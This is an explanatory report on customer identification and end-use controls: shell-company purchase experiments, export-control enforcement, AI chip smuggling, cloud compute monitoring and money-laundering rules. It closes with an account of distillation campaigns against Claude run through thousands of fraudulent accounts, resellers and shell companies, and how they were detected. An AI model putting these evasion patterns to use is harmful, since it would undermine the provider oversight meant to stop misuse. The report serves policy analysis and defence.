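Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do ask by sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. They published the results in a 2012 report and a 2014 book. The emails came from 21 invented consultants, who each wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his business confidential. Each asked about the price and which identity documents he would have to send. The researchers never bought a company, because signing legal papers under a false name would have been a crime.

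The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email, so that any difference in the replies would come from the wording. The baseline consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. The "corruption" consultant came from a country like Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government purchasing. The "terrorism" consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a profile that international guidance treated as a warning sign. In other versions, the consultant mentioned the international rule on identification, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

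A reply met the international standard only if the provider asked for a certified or notarised copy of a government photo ID. Some 48% of replies failed to ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for no documents at all. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, a later paper by the same team (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), counts slightly fewer emails, 7,146. In its totals, about a quarter of the replies asked for certified ID, another quarter asked for something weaker, and slightly more than a quarter refused the business.

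The next table covers the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. The figures are percentages of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | No reply | Refused | Asked for no ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.9 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Mentions the rule | 48.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Mentions penalties | 49.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 |
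| Offers extra money | 49.9 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Corruption | 53.6 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Terrorism | 58.1 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 |

The corruption profile should have prompted more questions, but it had almost no effect on the chance of getting an anonymous company. The researchers stress that fewer providers asked this customer for certified ID, but most of that drop comes from providers who didn't reply. Among those who did, about 33% asked the corruption consultant for certified ID, compared with 34% for the baseline customer.

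Providers ignored the terrorism profile more often and offered it an anonymous company less often. The effect of offering extra money is less clear than the researchers suggest. It reduced requests for certified ID, but the share of providers offering an anonymous company also fell, though that drop was not statistically significant.

To test whether firms were silently turning away suspicious customers, the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to every firm that had never replied, asking only whether it was still in business. About nine in ten ignored that too, so suspicion did not explain most of the silence.

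#### Rich countries did worse

"Global Shell Games" reports a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking about identity. The count was 7.8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Firms in the Cayman Islands, Jersey and the Bahamas never offered an anonymous company. Anonymous companies were easier to buy from American incorporation services than from providers in any other country except Kenya.

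In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% internationally. Only 10 of 1,722 American firms asked for certified ID. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues that covers 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found that firms in rich countries were significantly less compliant.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman infer that rich countries are unwilling to enforce the rule, since poorer ones manage to. Tax havens had also faced heavy pressure to tighten their laws, much of it from the same rich countries. In the 2022 paper, the strictness of each jurisdiction's laws in 2010 accounted for only about 17% of the variation in what its providers did.

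Strict providers demanded a lot of paperwork from honest customers. One in St Kitts wanted certified copies of a passport or driving licence, certified copies of two utility bills, and reference letters from a bank and a business associate, sent directly by their writers. An organised evader would email other providers instead. If each provider has an 8.7% chance of offering an anonymous company, as in the baseline, and the chances are independent, ten emails give about a 60% chance of at least one offer and 25 emails give about 90%.

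The experiment has limits. The researchers built their list of firms from Google searches because no complete list exists. They also recorded only what firms asked for by email, not what happened at the point of sale. Some firms may therefore have asked for documents later, and others may have accepted bad ones.

#### Ten years later, and at the banks

The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers of an anonymous company rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Findley and colleagues caution that the two pools of firms differed, so the small changes may mean little. But many countries had adopted new ownership laws in the decade between, and the results show no improvement.

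For a companion study of banks, the researchers formed 12 real companies. They then asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for corporate accounts, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Some of the companies came from places with a reputation for secrecy, corruption or terrorism, and others from Australia and New Zealand. Their stated yearly revenue was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

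The banks were more likely to ignore or refuse customers who showed signs of terrorist financing, but otherwise they barely distinguished between risky and harmless ones. They didn't favour richer customers either, which counts against simple greed as the explanation. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that banks follow routines regardless of who is asking. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the papers had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's papers might have been accepted. These results give a cloud provider little reason to treat a customer's business bank account as proof that somebody has already checked the owner.

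### Registers of owners

Governments have tried making companies declare their owners. The US Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN for a database closed to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. That left only foreign companies registered to do business there, a tiny fraction of the original number.

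The argument for the exemption was that reporting would burden small firms. A couple who own a bakery through a company would have had to learn that the rule existed, file a report, and update it when they moved house, and they would have faced penalties if they forgot. As in the earlier examples of identity checks, nearly everyone who complied would have been honest.

Supporters of the Act reply that shell companies have no staff or sales, so a rule that exempts small firms also exempts shells. Large companies were exempt from the start, mostly because they already report to some other authority. The exemption for domestic firms also lets a foreigner avoid the register by forming a company in Delaware, the kind of company that was so easy to get in the experiment.

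Someone also needs to check the entries in a register. Findley and colleagues note that the public registers promoted by Britain and the European Union do not require proof, and that the British one has listed a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven".

### Listed organisations and the companies they own

Before the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025, the Entity List covered only the names and addresses on it. A listed firm's subsidiary could buy freely if it had a different name and was not listed separately. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Two listed firms owning 25% each were enough. The Treasury already used the same test for sanctions.

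A seller can check a name against a list in seconds, but the Affiliates Rule also requires it to research each foreign customer's shareholders, and their shareholders. Most of that work falls on legitimate customers, who must supply the documents. The rule does not cover a company in which a group on the list holds 49%.

In November 2025, about six weeks after the rule took effect, the department suspended it for a year because of trade negotiations with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. Sellers must still prepare for the rule's possible return in January.

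The suspension matters less for very large rentals of compute, because under the November 2026 rule a Chinese group's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese whether or not anyone on the Entity List owns it.

### The university with two names

An ownership test does little to stop a listed buyer that uses another name. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. One of its customers was China's National University of Defense Technology, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day.

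Cadence's Chinese subsidiary went on selling to the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that employees of the subsidiary knew this. They installed equipment on the university's campus, and in May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the CAD Center's name in English and the university's only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Some employees hid the real customer from Cadence's compliance staff, and the employees who handled the sales earned commission.

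According to the Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, Cadence's customer database placed the CAD Center at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, and the university's campus included 54 Deya Road. The similar addresses gave the compliance staff a clue of their own. The Commerce Department alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. Under US export rules, a seller can break the law by ignoring such signs, even if nobody tells it who the customer really is.

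Cadence delivered about $45 million worth of goods before it dropped the customer in September 2020. It then agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with close links to the university. Cadence had confirmed that Phytium was a legally separate company, but this did not establish who would use the software. Deliveries to Phytium continued until February 2021. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million.

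A search of the Entity List for the CAD Center would have found nothing before June 2022, when the Commerce Department added the name. Comparing addresses might have worked, but software that flags every near match would also flag honest firms on the same street.

### What a cloud provider can learn about a new foreign company

Suppose a company formed in Singapore last month wants to rent a thousand advanced chips. The provider can confirm that the company exists, when it was formed and who its directors are. It can check the representative's passport, see which bank account the payments come from, and check names and addresses against the Entity List. It can also ask for the documents of every company further up the ownership chain.

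A provider cannot easily tell whether the owner named in a customer's papers is the real one or somebody lending a name. A private agreement that gives control to another person does not appear in any register. If the chain of ownership passes through a country that keeps owners' names secret, or never collects them, the provider has only the customer's word for where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is the fact the November 2026 rule depends on. Signed statements help the provider show that it asked, but an evader will sign false ones.

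An established customer has published accounts, past suppliers and years of ordinary bills that a provider can check against what the customer says about itself. A new company has none of these, and a genuine start-up can look just like a shell company, with one director, no sales and a home address. If the provider refuses every company without a history, it will turn away most honest founders, while an evader with enough money can still buy a company that is several years old.

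## Declaring and checking what a purchase is for

A seller can know who owns a customer without knowing what the customer will do with the goods. Exporters have long had to ask about the intended use, and American officials sometimes visit buyers to check the answers. They visit very few buyers, and a large number of AI chips seem to have reached China despite these checks. A cloud provider is in a better position than an exporter because it can see how much computing a customer does, but it usually cannot tell what the computing is for.

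### From the licence to the visit

An American company that wants to sell AI servers to a data centre in Malaysia must first find out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use. Under the November 2026 rule, advanced AI chips for Malaysia generally need a licence. The seller applies to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, which can have an official check the buyer before it decides.

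The buyer also signs an end-use statement. In it, the buyer typically names the company that will use the servers, states where the servers will be and what they are for, and promises not to pass them on without permission. A false statement is still useful because prosecutors can later charge someone who lied in it.

The seller must also heed warning signs. It should ask questions if a customer won't explain what the servers are for or orders more than its building could hold. A seller that ignores such signs can break the law, as Cadence did.

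After the servers ship, an official may visit the data centre. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might end up in Russia or Belarus, describes the procedure. A specialist picks a shipment from trade and licensing records and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer then visits to check whether the goods are there and whether the company is using them as it said it would. The specialist recommends a rating, and a supervisor decides.

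A "favorable" rating means the buyer is complying fully, and an "unfavorable" rating means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the business.

An unverified rating does not mean the buyer did anything wrong, but specialists are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list and nominate it for the public Unverified List. Exporters must take extra steps before selling to anyone on the public list. A small honest firm could end up there because it moved offices and forgot to tell its supplier.

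### How many buyers get a visit

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. Only 54 checks took place before shipment, and the rest took place afterwards. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it checked the buyer in advance for roughly one application in 560.

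The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected only 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit in the five fiscal years to 2024, or about one in 14,600. The total appears to include ordinary goods that raise no security concern, so the odds for sensitive items should be higher.

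The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the bureau's records. In 23 of these, nobody had made the visit. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Staff had also failed to put the buyers from 13 unsatisfactory checks on the watch list. Managers learned this from the audit. Their case system cannot send reminders, so staff have to look up each check by hand. The bureau agreed to supervise the process more closely.

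The earlier audit gives the outcomes of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus.

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavorable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

So officers were more than twice as likely to leave without an answer as to find signs of misuse. These shares don't describe exports in general, because specialists choose shipments that look risky. Their methods also vary. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use the bureau's guidelines for choosing shipments, and none had done a risk assessment. One searched transactions that were 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years.

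The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That share is much higher than in the Russia checks, but different officials chose the two sets of cases, for different reasons.

BIS has few people for this work. GAO counted 585 funded positions across the whole bureau in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and these include the staff who process licences. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, does some of the checks and also promotes American exports. In a review of firearms exports, GAO warned that without guidance BIS could not be sure that agency's employees were qualified or impartial.

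The bureau is hiring. Miller & Chevalier report that it received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2026 and has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team. More officers would make more visits, but a favorable rating reflects only conditions on the day of the visit, and the owner can move a server the following week.

### How many AI chips get through

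Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors uncover. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is based on press reports and assumptions about how smugglers operate. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

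Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate, which is larger partly because it also covers 2025. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. That median would be about a third of China's total AI compute. For 2024 alone, the median is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure.

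Epoch AI reached its total in two ways. It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers reporters had found and how much each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because some of the same deals appear on both sides and the first method depends heavily on a guess about what share of diversion is detected. The researchers' median guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the alleged total, and no court has yet decided either. The Hao Global case is firmer, since a plea deal supports a count of 1,776 chips.

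Public records confirm far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so the true volume is surely higher. But estimates in the billions of dollars rest on indictments, press reports and modelling.

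China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but part of it could be innocent, because importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they sent them.

Taken together, the evidence makes large-scale smuggling very likely, though the true figure could be half the median or twice as much.

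CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls. In the earlier inequality, these smugglers have a very large W, and stricter rules can raise it further. According to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months after the United States restricted another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025.

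#### The Super Micro charges

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two others with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors also accuse them of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, according to Choudhury (2026) in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*. If this is true, an inspection took place but failed because the inspector could not tell that the equipment was fake.

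Prosecutors also say that the intermediary company could not have stored or used so many servers. An honest seller should notice that, but people inside this seller were allegedly part of the scheme, and the first steps of end-use control all depend on the seller.

The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China, and Epoch AI's researchers infer from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

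In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia worker, over exports of Super Micro servers to China, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). In the United States, 17 defendants in six investigations have faced charges of smuggling chips under the current administration.

Prosecution is slow, however. A case generally takes four or five years, and during the two fiscal years that the Russia audit covered, BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus and closed seven. BIS imposed $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025, up from $10 million in 2024, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from Cadence.

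#### Megaspeed and the espionage allegation

An on-site check may settle little, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check on site and interviewed the chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

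Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of the company's equipment came to about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the difference of 50,000 as possible diversion. Chips can also be missing from an inventory because they are in storage or in transit, so Epoch AI's model allows that none of the 50,000 may have reached China.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026 over an allegation that a former Megaspeed executive, who knew Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, was a Chinese spy. Huang told members of Congress that he did not believe the executive was a spy when they interacted and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and sources say the company is not the subject of the investigation, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed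 by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

There were no public charges or court filings by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore police had found no offence but are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

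End-use control is concerned with where the chips are, whether or not the executive was a spy. The two departments' statement came 17 months after the visit and does not establish the chips' location.

#### Proposals to follow the chips

Some proposals would rely less on paperwork. CNAS wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and wants BIS to require such proof regularly as a condition of some licences. This would raise an evader's costs for every chip, while an honest owner might hardly notice it. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends certified distributors and approved shipping companies. That would secure chips in transit, but small distributors would need one more approval.

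Neither idea would show what a chip is computing, and neither would do much about sales inside the United States, where a buyer doesn't normally need an export licence. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners.

### What lawful exporters pay

The first burden on an honest exporter is the wait for a licence. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, compared with 60 in 2024 and a legal benchmark of 90. The bureau presents this as a success, given that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. Miller & Chevalier, whose review runs to mid-2026, say that processing became slower on average. Both accounts can be right if most of the slowdown came in 2026, or if many applications were still pending at the end of 2025, because an average of finished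 applications leaves those out.

Delays may get worse. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes a lawyer who calls the bureau "chronically understaffed" and expects longer waits for applications that the bureau must report to Congress under a new law. The November rule also adds licence requirements for five countries.

A large company may be able to plan around a two-month wait. A start-up that needs a server abroad to finish a product may run out of money during the wait, or buy a less suitable chip that needs no licence. Licensing statistics don't include sales that companies abandoned before applying.

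Exporters must also put effort into learning the rules, which the welfare research calls a learning cost. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15% more than the year before. Even large companies get the rules wrong. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch, which had reported its own violations, accepted a penalty of about $36 million for sales to Huawei. BIS said that Bosch's small US export control team had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a new rule in 2020.

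Much of this cost is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's sales. Suppose, for illustration, that a compliance officer and screening software cost $200,000 a year. That is 0.02% of sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year and 4% for one that sells $5 million. The small firm can do without the officer, but then it either runs a greater risk of a penalty or refuses foreign orders that would have been legal.

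### What a cloud provider can see

In June 2025 the Malaysian government was looking into a report that Chinese engineers had used Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres to build AI models that they planned to take home, according to Fortune (2025). An officer who visited such a data centre might have found every server where the paperwork said it was, because people who rent compute can take away what they build and leave the chips in place.

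A cloud provider keeps control of its chips and already measures their use for billing. Heim and Egan (2023) conclude in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that controls based on this information don't require a trade-off with privacy. This conclusion seems premature, because a customer who accepts measurement for billing hasn't necessarily agreed that the provider may pass the figures to a government.

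In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think providers could probably develop ways to use billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is used to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one (inference).

The two kinds of work tend to produce different patterns of chip use and network traffic, which a provider can observe without opening the customer's files. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results over the network. A service that answers users' questions needs less traffic between distant chips, and it gets busier when its users are awake.

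These traces have become harder to interpret since 2024. Developers now do more of their training by having a model attempt many tasks and learn from the results, so a training run can include long periods that look like inference. Some scientific simulations also keep many chips busy and constantly exchanging data, as training does. Heim and colleagues list evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer who knows what the provider looks for may be able to disguise the work.

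A provider cannot tell what kind of data a customer is training on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which normally hides the work from the provider, could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. That would suit an honest company with trade secrets, if it had engineers who could set up the proof.

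The purpose of a purchase is even harder to check. Two customers might each rent 2,000 chips for a month to train an image model, one to find tumours in scans and the other to pick out military vehicles in satellite photographs, and their bills could be identical. The November rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems has this problem, because these systems can run on the same chips as a chatbot. A data centre that wants to use the exemption has to rely on the customer's description or ask for more information.

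### Where a stated purpose is easiest to check

A company that sells access to a finished model can see much more, because the customer's requests pass through its own system.

| | Chips sold abroad | Rented compute | Access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller can observe | Whether the chips are there on the day of a visit | Number of chips, hours, activity and network traffic; probably whether the work is training | The text of requests and answers, if the contract allows it |
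| What it cannot observe | What the chips compute and where they go next | The data and the purpose | What the user does with the answer |
| What it can do about a false statement | Refuse further sales | Cut off the chips | Refuse a request or close the account |

Suppose a customer tells an AI company that it is building a homework helper for schools, then sends the company's model thousands of questions about breaking into bank software. The company's software can detect the mismatch within hours. If the customer had instead rented chips and run its own model, the cloud provider would have seen only that a few machines were busy.

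Reading a customer's whole conversation helps little when the stated purpose and the misuse the company fears would involve the same requests, as in BlueDot's example of a security firm and bank robbers. The company then has to look for evidence outside the conversation, such as a contract with the owner of the system the customer says it is testing.

Stated purposes are also often vague or out of date for honest reasons. A student may write "research" because they don't yet know what they will try, and a start-up that began with homework help may move into tutoring nurses. If the company treats every departure from the stated purpose as suspicious, it will flag people who have changed their plans, while an evader can write a statement broad enough to cover almost anything.

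Some legitimate users, such as law firms and hospitals, may be unwilling or legally unable to let an AI company's staff read their requests. Some business customers therefore negotiate terms under which the company doesn't keep the text. The company then knows little more about their use than a cloud provider would: how much there is, when it happens and what the customer says it is for.

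## Split accounts, resellers and monitoring after admission

An AI company can see much more of what its customers do than an exporter can, but it sees them one account at a time. Someone who controls thousands of accounts can spread work across them so that each looks like an ordinary user's. Banks have long faced a similar problem with customers who split up cash deposits. They responded by monitoring customers after accepting them, and AI companies have begun to do the same.

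### Cash in smaller sums

Structuring means splitting cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. It is a crime even if the money was obtained legally.

The obvious remedy is to add the sums together. Under the current rule, described in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, a bank files a report if one customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a business day, even across different times, branches or accounts. Three $4,000 cash deposits on a Monday would therefore trigger a report. But a bank can only add up sums that it knows belong to the same person. It cannot see the customer's deposits at other banks, and it may not realise that several people are depositing money for someone else.

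It is just as easy to suspect an honest customer. A restaurant that takes in about $9,000 in cash every night will deposit about $9,000 every morning, and its bank statement will look like that of someone avoiding the limit.

Banks therefore also file suspicious-activity reports, which depend on judgement. If a customer's behaviour doesn't fit what the bank knows about them, the bank tells FinCEN, and the law forbids it to tell the customer. Structuring still turns up in these reports more than fifty years after the Bank Secrecy Act. Banks described apparent structuring in reports about suspected human smuggling, according to a FinCEN analysis summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). Banks filed about 3% of those reports, but theirs covered 61% of the money, roughly $3 billion.

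### Millions of reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier they filed 4.3 million. In the latest year they also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

Investigators searched this data 63.9 million times in the year. About 61.4 million of those searches came from federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, so many were probably automatic. A search also doesn't mean that the report helped.

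The tax authority's criminal investigators provide better evidence. Of the investigations they opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing, nearly always a suspicious-activity report. In 88.6%, the main subject had at least one filing. The reports therefore seem to help more with building cases against existing suspects than with finding new ones. The 88.6% may overstate how useful the filings are, because two thirds of the subjects had a cash report, as do many shops and restaurants that nobody is investigating.

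FinCEN's review doesn't give the share of suspicious-activity reports that turned out to concern a crime. There is reason to expect it to be low, because a bank in doubt is safer filing. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the same year, on TD Bank, a casino and the cash-transport company Brink's, whereas a bank that reports an innocent customer faces nothing comparable.

### How much criminal money the system stops

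The best-known estimate of what anti-money laundering rules achieve, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

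Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings cannot be definitive. Criminals don't report their income, so nobody observes the $3 trillion directly. Official estimates also vary. The website interest.co.nz cites a United Nations figure of 0.2% from 2011 and a Europol figure of 1.1% for Europe from 2016, which is eleven times Pol's.

A more basic objection is that the share of criminal money seized is an incomplete measure of effectiveness. Pol himself used it only as an "interim proxy" in an earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths*. It doesn't count cases where a fraudster gives up because no bank will take the money, or where bank records help to convict a drug dealer who has already spent it. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, tried several approaches and agree that effectiveness is hard to measure, but they still find the system expensive and think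 it "seems far from effective".

Pol's exact figure deserves little weight, then, but even by Europol's estimate, criminals keep about 99% of their profits. AI companies have the same trouble with measurement, because they can count the accounts they have banned but don't know how many abusive ones they have missed.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic described three campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, and attributed them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

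Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

The exchanges average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. In a June letter to lawmakers about a later campaign, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day.

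These are averages, and some accounts were surely much busier than others. But if a provider had reviewed every account with more than 100 exchanges a day, the average account in the spring campaign would have been far below the limit, and reviewers would have spent much of their time on honest programmers.

#### What gave them away

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized requests in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans.

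The content of the requests also mattered. One request asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are hard to explain as ordinary use.

Using many accounts can defeat checks on each one, but it also gives a provider more chances to discover the group. If each of 500 fraudulent accounts independently has a 1% chance of doing something that exposes it, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If the provider can then link that account to the others, for example through a shared payment card, it can close them all.

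Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them individually, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

Legitimate users can also look like a coordinated group. If a lecturer sets 200 students the same assignment, they may send nearly identical questions within the same hour, from one university network, on accounts that one department pays for. The provider could clear this up by checking the department's registration and emailing the lecturer before it bans any accounts.

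#### Tighter programmes for students and start-ups

According to Anthropic, people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes. The company responded by strengthening verification for all three.

The choice makes sense in terms of cost, because programmes like these typically offer cheaper access or more of it, which lowers m, the evader's cost for each further account, or raises W, what each account is worth. But the programmes are meant to help people with little money or few credentials, who may also find stricter verification hardest to pass. Anthropic did not describe the new requirements or say how many genuine students and founders have failed them since.

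#### Comparing notes between providers

Actors can also spread a campaign across several companies, as depositors can spread cash across banks. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and services that combine access to several models compare activity with one another. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

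Banks have been allowed to share information with each other since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, but they make limited use of this permission. FinCEN reports that about 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so, and that some 65,000 suspicious-activity reports mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025, between 1% and 2% of the total. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because when one company wrongly suspects a customer, others may come to suspect them as a result.

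Training a large model on rented chips is much harder to split across cloud providers than running a finished model for many users. The chips used in training constantly exchange data, and this exchange is much slower between providers.

### Customers the provider never meets

Even if every account is paid for honestly, a provider that checks a reseller still doesn't know who the reseller's customers are. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have addressed this for cloud accounts by requiring foreign resellers to run the same checks on their customers.

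Anthropic found several ways in which Claude's answers had reached people it had never admitted. Over ten days, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed Claude's answers to the customers, who thought they were using Kimi. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax, so a provider trying to identify the beneficial owner would probably have got no further than the shell company.

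SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors. Buying recordings doesn't require an account, so identity checks on Claude's users couldn't have stopped SenseTime directly. Monitoring might catch the intermediaries that make the recordings, but the provider can't take back conversations they have already sold.

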